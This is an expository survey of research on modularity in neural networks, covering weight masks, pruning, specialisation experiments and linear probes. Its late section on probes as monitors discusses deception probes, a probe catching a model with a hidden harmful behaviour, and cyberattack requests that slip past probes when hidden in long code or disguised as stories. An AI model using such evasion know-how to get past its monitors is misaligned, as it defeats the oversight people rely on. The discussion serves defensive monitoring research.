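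### Starting from the function

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object to clustering neurons at all. They argue that the weights do the computing and that neurons can be mere "wires", so two functions might share neurons but use different weights.

Csordás and colleagues start from a function and look for the weights responsible. They freeze a trained network's weights and give each one a probability of being kept. They train these probabilities on one part of the task, with a penalty for keeping weights. The final mask either keeps or removes each weight, leaving a smaller network for that part of the task.

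In one experiment, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The table shows a feedforward network's accuracy when tested on one sum at a time.

| Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 100% |
| mask for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| all except that mask | 20% | 94% |
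| mask for the second sum | 1% | 100% |
| all except that mask | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would score 1%. Removing either mask ruined one sum and left the other mostly intact. This is a fairly clean double dissociation, scoring about 0.71 on the measure that Saha and colleagues use. A recurrent network separated the sums even more completely. Both networks had therefore learned addition twice, although they could have learned it once and reused it.

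The separation was less complete when the two functions had the same inputs and outputs. In a network that had to either add or multiply two numbers, the two masks shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. This also matters for visible modules, because many of the cleanest examples, including the absolute-value network and formula (a), have separate inputs and outputs for each part.

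They also looked for weights needed for only one class in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a mask on every class except one, leaving that class's output connections in place. Accuracy fell sharply on the excluded class but only a little on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, for instance, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often have the same blue background. This can be true even though groups of neurons were not tied to classes, because the weights that serve one class may be scattered among neurons that serve many, where clustering the neurons would not find them.

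Masks, like the search for directions, have the weakness that a researcher must name the function in advance. Choosing which weights to keep is also a kind of training, so it could produce a solution that the original network did not use. Zhang (2026) warns in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that this can happen when researchers train masks on the correct answers instead of the network's own decisions.

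Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two numbers, a and b. They silenced each weight in turn, rather than training a mask, and measured how much each of the five answers changed. For each answer, they then kept the roughly 25% of weights with the largest effects and silenced the rest.

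With no penalty on the weights, the remaining network only partly preserved the chosen function. With a strong enough L1 penalty, a much smaller set of weights performed it almost as well as the full network, while performance on the other functions fell. An L2 penalty worked much less well. Shi and colleagues also measured how specific each important weight was to a single function. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. Ordinary training may therefore leave functions much more entangled than training with a penalty does, even on a task with named parts. Each function had its own outputs, though, which may have helped the last layers specialise.

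### Tasks whose parts are known

Nobody knows which sub-tasks a good network trained on photographs should have, so a failure to find them is hard to interpret. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoided this problem by building tasks from logical operations such as AND and OR, so they knew the correct division into sub-tasks in advance.

In their simplest task, outputs y1 and y2 depended only on inputs x1 and x2, while y3 and y4 depended only on x3 and x4. They trained networks to perfect accuracy and checked whether the weights reflected this division. For each input and output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between the two, then added up the products. The paths within each half of the task were significantly stronger than those between the halves in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three.

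These deeper networks got every answer right, so y3 can't have depended on x1 in any way that changed an answer. The strong paths between the halves must have cancelled out or been blocked by ReLU. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce separate functions without a matching structure in the weights, even on a task that divides perfectly.

Patil and colleagues revealed the structure by pruning the network. They repeatedly removed a few neurons and retrained it until they could remove no more without losing accuracy, then did the same with individual connections. Removing neurons first mattered. Removing connections alone was enough to separate two functions with different inputs, but it often failed to reveal a densely connected function whose result several outputs reused.

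To find modules in the pruned networks, Patil and colleagues grouped neurons in the same layer that led to the same later neurons, then merged groups in neighbouring layers that had enough connections between them. When a network had to name two digits placed side by side in an image, it formed two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials, much like the two halves of the absolute-value network.

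The method worked less well on a harder task, in which each network read two digits and computed three logical functions of them. It usually found three modules near the output, but it found separate modules for the two digits only in deeper networks, and it rarely divided the middle layers correctly. Depth also mattered in the logical tasks, where a network with fewer layers than the task had stages merged some of the stages into one module. A researcher who didn't already know the task could easily have mistaken the merged module for a single function.

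### Do the results hold in newer networks?

Zhang (2026) repeated the clustering test on vision transformers, which classify images using the same basic design as language models. The main model, DeiT-III, was more clusterable than its shuffles before any pruning, as Filan and colleagues had found for older ImageNet networks. The difference in n-cut between the shuffles and the real network was 0.27 before pruning, 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after pruning 90%. Much of the increase depended on which weights pruning removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among their existing positions, the difference at 70% was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

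Zhang then tested whether the network's decisions had also become simpler or more separate. For each of 100 classes, he looked for a small circuit that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class when every other part was set to its average activation.

| Network | Difference in n-cut from shuffles | Average circuit, share of the network's parts | Parts common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size |
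|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.27 | 15.0% | 0.177 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8% | 0.184 |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8% | 0.197 |

The weights became much more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger and shared slightly more of their parts. Each circuit does seem to contain weights that are especially important for its class. In a network that Zhang had pruned but not retrained, restoring the weights inside a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

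This is strong evidence against using a clusterability score to measure how separate a network's functions are. It is weaker evidence about the clusters themselves, because Zhang did not remove them one at a time as Hod and colleagues did. It is also consistent with the success of pruning in *Neural Sculpting*. Patil and colleagues removed whole neurons as well as connections, retrained after every round, and got their best results on tasks with completely separate parts. ImageNet's classes, by contrast, share many visual features, so there is much less reason for a network to process them separately.

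Training a network to be clusterable doesn't necessarily give its clusters separate functions either. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found that the clusters in existing trained models were highly entangled, so they trained networks with a penalty for interactions between clusters. These networks had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular tasks.

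Ordinary networks may still have specialised parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, tested on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Ablating the neurons that mattered most for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The difference was clearest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it. It was smaller for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%.

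The researchers found these neurons with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, not by clustering the weights. Clustering might well miss them. Most of the important neurons for all four domains are in the same middle and later layers, where they read from and add to the same set of values, so neurons with different functions may have very similar connections.

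## How sharply must a network be divided before its parts specialise?

Researchers who study ordinary networks can't control which modules training produces, and these are usually poorly separated. Béna and Goodman built separation into their networks and varied it to find out how much is enough for the parts to specialise.

### Two halves that need to share one bit

In the 2021 version of the study, each network had two halves of 100 neurons. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its own half, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves was present. Each half received its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even).

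The halves can solve this task while exchanging very little information. Each could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. But training doesn't force this division of labour, and with enough connections a half could also learn to recognise the other half's digit.

Structural modularity here depends only on p. A half with N neurons contains N² connections, and pN² more run in each direction between the halves, so the share of connections inside the halves is 1/(1 + p). A random shuffle would put half of them there. The modularity score Q is the difference:

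Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

| Q | p | Connections in each direction, out of 10,000 | Average per neuron from the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 1,765 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 1,111 | 11 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |

Q is a poor scale for comparing very sparse networks, because cutting the connections from 101 to one raises it by only about 0.01. This form of Q also doesn't account for connection strength.

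### Did the halves specialise?

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. Each gives a half one score for its own digit and another for the other half's digit, which they combine as

specialisation = (own − other)/(own + other).

A value of 1 means that the half deals only with its own digit, and 0 means that it treats both alike.

One measure of specialisation is a kind of probe. The researchers put a bottleneck of five neurons between each half and its output, trained the network on the main task, and froze it. They then retrained only the connections after the bottleneck to identify one chosen digit. The bottleneck is needed because without it, a retrained output could identify the digits very well even if the recurrent weights were random.

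Another measure uses weight masks, much like those of Csordás and colleagues, to search for the 5% of weights that best identify one digit, then counts how many are in each half. The remaining measure is a correlation, because a half that ignores the other digit should have similar activations whenever its own digit is the same.

The bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where each neuron has about one connection from the other half. The weight-mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, a network could show "little to no functional specialization".

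These different measures broadly agree, which is reassuring, but none of them tests the original task after removing half of the network. In the latest version, retitled *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman replaced the masks with a form of ablation. They trained a new output on both halves to name the digits, then silenced one half. This locates information that a new output can use, but the network itself may not rely on that information.

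The main result survived these changes. With 25 neurons in each half, the networks were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4.

The measures may also have missed a division of labour. In these experiments each half produced its own answer, and the network used the more confident one. Béna and Goodman found that one half often ended up making the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. They point out that this is arguably specialisation too, since one half decides while the other supplies context.

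### Paths that cross the boundary

A recurrent network reuses its connections at every time step, so a signal that at first stays in one half can later cross to the other. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) propose that structural modules become functional modules only if these multi-step paths also stay within the modules.

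A simple count shows why this could matter for Béna and Goodman's networks. On average, the share of k-step paths that end in the opposite half from where they started is

(1 − (2Q)^k)/2.

At Q = 0.35, only 15% of single connections cross between the two halves. But a signal from the first time step passes between hidden neurons four times before the network answers, and 38% of four-step paths end in the opposite half from where they started, compared with 50% if the halves were completely mixed. That share falls to 4% at Q = 0.49, and to 0.04% with only one connection in each direction. This calculation treats all paths as equally strong, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a network that looks well divided might still share most of its information between its halves.

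Sharma and colleagues also take the strength of each path into account. If the matrix W holds all of a network's weights, the entries of W^k add up the k-step paths between each pair of neurons, with each path counted as the product of its weights. They combine paths of different lengths as

R = Σ (αW*)^k, for k from 2 to L + 1,

where L is the number of time steps and W* is W divided by its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how much repeated steps amplify a signal. They set α to 0.8, which reduces the influence of longer paths. The part of R that runs from inputs to outputs estimates how strongly each input can affect each output.

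The researchers trained recurrent networks with 16 hidden neurons on inputs in four groups. The networks had to report each group's average or combine the averages in various ways. The researchers then correlated R, and separately the weights among the hidden neurons, with the ideal pattern of influence for each task.

| Task | Multi-step paths | Weights among hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging each group | 0.99 | 0.24 |
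| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The comparison is biased against the weights because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons in a perfectly modular hidden layer would make its weights correlate poorly with the ideal pattern, but would not change the paths from inputs to outputs. The high correlations for R are also less surprising than they look, because any network that does the task well must send each input's influence to the right outputs. They show which inputs affect which outputs, but not which hidden neurons form a module.

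When the useful signal arrived only at every other time step, the expected groups appeared in paths of two, four and six steps and largely disappeared in paths of three and five. A researcher could use this pattern to work out from the weights when the network was using its input. However, the calculation leaves out the fixed function each neuron applies, so it can fail as badly as multiplying the weights did for the absolute-value network, where the paths cancelled to zero.

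Sharma and colleagues did not test their proposal about module boundaries. They suggest testing it by calculating R for networks with different degrees of structural modularity. Béna and Goodman's networks would be an obvious place to start.

### Scarce resources and shared inputs

In the latest version of their study, Béna and Goodman varied many factors besides the number of connections. The network's halves specialised more when it had fewer neurons or fewer connections between the halves, but which of these mattered depended on the inputs.

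The number of connections between the halves mattered most when each half saw only its own digit, since information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both halves saw both digits, the size of each half mattered most, and the halves began to specialise once each was too small to recognise both digits on its own. Specialisation was far weaker overall with shared inputs, much as in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues.

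Specialisation also depended on the training data. The halves did not specialise if the two digits were often the same, presumably because knowing one digit already revealed a lot about the other. They specialised more when they instead received letters from separate sets. Two networks with the same Q can therefore differ in how specialised their halves are.

### Specialisation can change during a single run

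Béna and Goodman also measured specialisation at each time step. With a constant image, halves with many connections between them lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate, after which it changed little. With noisy images, specialisation kept falling, probably because each time step brought new information worth sharing.

In another test, the digits appeared at different times. When only one digit was visible, the half that normally received the other digit began to represent the visible one instead, and did so faster in networks with more connections between the halves. Once both digits were visible, each half specialised in its own digit at first, but this faded, again faster in networks with more connections.

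The weights stay fixed during a run, so they cannot show these changes. They may show which routes information can take, but what a group of neurons represents can depend on what information has arrived and how long the network has had to share it.

### How far does the two-part task generalise?

The threshold of 0.49 should not be applied to other networks, because the highest possible Q depends on the number of groups. For g groups of equal size it is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four. The BIMT network for rearranging four objects had an average Q of 0.63, which is impossible with two groups, and that score also took connection strength into account. A score above 0.49 therefore doesn't show that this network was past the point at which modules specialise.

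The task may also have affected the threshold. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialisation might require such extreme sparsity because the halves need to exchange only one bit. They propose varying how much information the halves must exchange. A task that required each half to receive full information about the other's digit would presumably allow less specialisation, however few connections there were.

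Still, ordinary networks seem to be far from any such threshold. Golechha and colleagues divided a layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters and found that about 60% of the total squared weight was inside the clusters, compared with 50% expected by chance. Subtracting the chance figure, as in the formula for Q, gives about 0.1. If Q = 0.35 is too low to imply specialised halves even on a task designed for them, 0.1 is very weak evidence that the clusters specialise.

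Béna and Goodman acknowledge that by studying only the two halves, they may also have missed functions spread across both. Saha and colleagues found that recurrent networks had separate directions for two tasks but no separate groups of neurons. Those networks used tanh, as did the 2021 networks, so two halves that both represent both digits might likewise keep them in different directions.

Shi and colleagues imposed no boundary between parts of the network, but their L1 penalty still produced specialised sets of weights. They later found similar sets in a small transformer, although how well the sets separated the tasks varied. They also connected two sets from an arithmetic network without retraining, using the addition set to compute a + b and passing the result to the multiplication set. With stronger penalties, the connected sets computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full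 network.

These results fit Béna and Goodman's finding that scarcity encourages specialisation. But Shi and colleagues specified the tasks, so the results don't show that scarcity would have the same effect when nobody has defined the parts in advance.

### Separate activity without separate weights

Training can also target the activity of the halves directly. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks with a penalty on the mutual information between two groups of neurons, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

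In the experiments, networks had either to remember two independent on-or-off values or to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. Q was calculated twice, once from the correlations between neurons' activations and once from the weights. Most of the networks also had an L2 penalty.

| Task | Q from activations | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Signal separation | 0.375 | 0.088 |
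| Signal separation without L2 | 0.380 | 0.013 |

In the last row, Q is 0.013, which in Béna and Goodman's formula means that connections between the groups are about 95% as strong as those inside them. A drawing of those weights would show almost no division, yet the two groups' activity clearly differed.

In the memory task, the groups' activity also separated earlier than their weights. Q from activations rose quickly in the first 300 training steps, while Q from weights rose more slowly. Someone who checked only the weights partway through training could miss a separation already present in the activity.

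Tomoda and colleagues call the activation score "functional modularity", but these results are weaker evidence about function than that name suggests. Training explicitly discouraged the groups from sharing information, so it isn't surprising that their activity became less correlated. The two scores also come from different kinds of matrix, so the difference in their sizes means little.

Low mutual information also doesn't necessarily mean that the groups have divided the work. In 10 of the 20 memory networks, no clear modules appeared in the weights. The researchers describe these networks as functionally specialised, but in the example they show, one group handled both memories while the other had lost most of its connections. The unused group's activity was mostly noise, which kept the penalty low even though the group did none of the work.

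### Making groups compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, also try to produce specialised groups without constraining the weights. They divide a layer into groups of neurons and, for each image, keep only the most active group. One added loss term rewards a clear winner for each image, and another rewards using all the groups about equally across many images. Neither term uses the image labels.

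They argue that this is better than the clusterability penalty that Golechha and colleagues used, which they say reduces accuracy and does not make groups specialise in meaningful categories. Their results support only part of this claim. The table compares the methods when the network is divided into four groups. The last column measures how much the most active group reveals about an image's class, from 0 (nothing) to a maximum of about 1.39.

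| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Information about class, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 49.0% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 48.9% | 0.649 |

The clusterability penalty can reduce performance, depending on the task. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100, nearly the same drop as competition caused, and did not lower it on CIFAR-100. Golechha and colleagues had also trained a small transformer to do modular addition perfectly with every component completely clusterable. But when they tested the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, the clustered version did worse than the ordinary one.

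The difference in the last column is large, and similar classes, such as dog breeds, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. But competition trains the network to make the winning group depend on the image, and the clusterability penalty doesn't, so ablation is a fairer test. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that was usually most active for it, then removed each group in turn. The table shows how many percentage points further accuracy fell on a group's own classes than on the others.

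| Training | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |

By this measure, clustered groups specialised, and in the second layer they specialised more than competing groups. Compared with ordinary training, competition had almost no effect in the second layer but a clear effect in the third. Each kind of training was run only once, so small differences mean little.

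The clustered groups were very uneven, though. In the third layer, one clustered group was the most active for 86 of the 100 classes, while each competing group was the most active for 23 to 28. But the competing groups were not fully separate, since removing one from that layer lowered accuracy on the other groups' classes by about 9 points on average.

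## What does a probe add, and what can it not show?

Béna and Goodman couldn't determine from the weights alone what each half of a network represented, so they trained new outputs on its activations. This is a form of probing, which works on networks of any size, with or without visible modules.

### Building a probe

A researcher starts by choosing a property of the input and a place in the network, such as one layer. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know the property, and record the activations. They then fit a small model to predict the property from those activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

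probability of "yes" = logistic(w · h + β), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In this formula, h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's own weights, and the bias β is a constant. The researcher fits the probe by adjusting w and β to make the correct labels as probable as possible, then tests it on new inputs and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

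In the absolute-value network, a probe on neurons a and b can detect whether |x1| is greater than 1 by using weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. It can detect whether x1 is positive or negative by using weights of 1 and −1 and no bias.

Probes are most useful where a drawing of the network shows no structure. In the rotated copying network, where clustering finds no groups, a probe for x1 on the neurons u and v would learn weights of about 0.71 each, which give the direction that carries x1. A probe also shows what information is present on real inputs, which the weights alone can't show. Liu and colleagues likewise needed activations to find where their small transformer represented an unknown slope.

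### When two properties always occur together

Suppose x2 equals x1 in every example a researcher collects. A probe that adds a and b then predicts |x2| perfectly, even on new inputs from the same source. But no connection leads from a or b to y2. If x1 and x2 are both 3, ablating a and b changes y1 from 3 to 0 and leaves y2 at 3.

The probe shows that a and b contain |x2| on these data, but it does not show that the network uses them to compute |x2|. In this case the weights rule that out, because there is no path from a or b to y2.

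More varied data would expose it too. For the inputs 3 and −2, the probe predicts that |x2| is 3, but the correct value is 2. Fitting the probe to all four hidden neurons wouldn't solve the problem, because many different sets of probe weights fit the original data equally well. The set with the smallest sum of squared weights puts 0.5 on each neuron and predicts 2.5 for the same inputs.

Researchers can rarely answer the question so easily from a transformer's weights, because most parts can affect most later parts through the values that all layers share. Those who probe language models therefore rely on other checks.

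### Did the network or the probe do the work?

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much this matters for ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes on its activations to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever that word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

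| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it could memorise most of the random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same size was slightly more accurate with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

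Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Some probes are far more accurate than control probes trained on shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on small networks to detect whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while the controls stayed within 0.2 points of 50%.

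A control task doesn't show whether training put the information into the network, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the trained language model BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on the trained model's middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies.

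A probe can beat a random guess even on a random network, because the network still passes on a scrambled version of the words, and a word like "awful" reveals a lot about a review. Beating a random guess is therefore poor evidence that BERT's training produced the information, though this doesn't mean that BERT lacks it.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find the sign of x1 in the absolute-value network, although neither output depends on it. The sign is a by-product of computing |x1|, and adding a and b removes it.

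Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, also found that a probe can detect information a network did not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only past-tense sentences, so that knowing the tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

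Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a network of the same type on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy was 82.5% if the network started with those vectors and 61.4% if it started with random ones. A probe on a finished network may therefore detect information left over from an earlier stage of training.

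A researcher can test whether a network uses the information by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until a new probe scored at most one point above guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

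For a probe with a single direction w, each round replaces the activations h with

h − ((h · w)/(w · w)) w.

In the absolute-value network, the direction for the sign of x1 is (1, −1). If x1 is 3, then a and b are 3 and 0, and removing that direction changes both to 1.5. If x1 is −3, both also become 1.5. No probe on a and b can then recover the sign, but y1 is still 3 in both cases, so computing y1 doesn't require the sign.

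Elazar and colleagues added two controls. Deleting anything might harm BERT, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. Because deleting a property may delete others correlated with it, they gave the property's correct labels back as extra inputs, retrained the output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
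|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for parts of speech are convincing because deleting this information did far more damage than deleting random directions, and accuracy recovered when the labels were restored. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues count it as important too. BERT has only 768 directions at this point, so deleting 738 of them at random also ruins its performance, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%.

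Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can find but the model may not use. A probe finds them easily in BERT, yet deleting them made BERT's predictions very slightly better when it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% by 0.8 points, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end.

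They found almost no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much BERT depended on it. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property. But Barez and colleagues caution that a network whose behavior doesn't change after information is removed may have a second copy of that information, or another way to get the answer.

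### Do newer models use what probes find?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and split its activations into 16,384 learned features. They ranked these features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 that most affected the model's answer.

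Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for features on both lists and 8.5% for those that ranked highly only for the probe.

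Part of the problem is that, as with drawings of weights, the size of a probe's weight on a feature doesn't show how active that feature is. When the researchers also took activity into account, the 16 features they chose flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that lined up best with the probe's weights.

Even a well-controlled removal can be hard to interpret. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could predict how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes found had almost no effect. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Further tests indicated that the probes'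 directions help to determine where attention goes, so the small effect of removing them does not show that nesting depth is unused.

Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet patching those activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from activations that no longer had any effect on the answer.

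### What happens when the data change?

Language models have close parallels to the correlated inputs in the absolute-value network. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones, which suggests that the probes detected something that merely accompanied truth in the training data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos tested probes for harmful requests. The probes kept working on later versions of the same models, but they were partly detecting alarming language, and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

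The most detailed figures come from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts hid a request among huge amounts of code. The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they asked to classify the same prompts.

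| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short request barely changes the result in a long prompt. If 100 tokens score +5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. The redesigned probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It works on long prompts despite training only on short ones, so the information must have been in the activations all along, and the linear probe failed on long prompts because of how it combined its scores.

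Better probe design helped much less against attacks disguised as stories, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes also need varied training data. Kumar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Probes for deceptive answers failed when the writing style changed, but after training on several styles, they ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one about 98% of the time, even in styles not included in their training data.

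Probes vary in how well they work on new data. In *Legible Failures* (2026), probes were better than the model's own confidence at detecting when it had mixed up details from its prompt, and this remained true in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of distractions changed. But *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether an answer is correct often got worse on new datasets, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on each dataset did well, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

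### Why use probes anyway?

Probes need very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with four billion weights takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Fitting a probe to a 27-billion-weight model is routine, although nobody could usefully draw or cluster a model that large.

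This makes probes practical as monitors. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more compute, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% of requests for refusal. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check, not directly to a refusal. Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues.

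A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, even if the model doesn't use that information. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected, with near-perfect separation, when a model with a hidden harmful behaviour was about to show it. The probe's training data contained no examples of the behaviour or its trigger. For monitoring, a causal explanation matters much less than whether the signal stays reliable on new kinds of input and under deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

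Probes can also suggest where to intervene. In the usual procedure, described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers train a probe on each candidate part of a model, rank the parts by accuracy, and test the best ones causally. But the ranking is sometimes useless. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, distinguished reasoning tasks perfectly at all 32 layers, apparently from telltale words. A probe limited to one direction pointed to the first 16 layers, which included the layer where interventions had their effect, but it couldn't single out that layer.

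## What do ablation and activation patching add, and when do they fail?

A probe can rank a network's parts by how much information they contain, but only an intervention can show which parts the output depends on. A drawing of the weights has the same limitation as a probe. For example, the drawing of the modular addition network showed three branches, but Liu and colleagues had to ablate them to learn that most correct answers needed all three.

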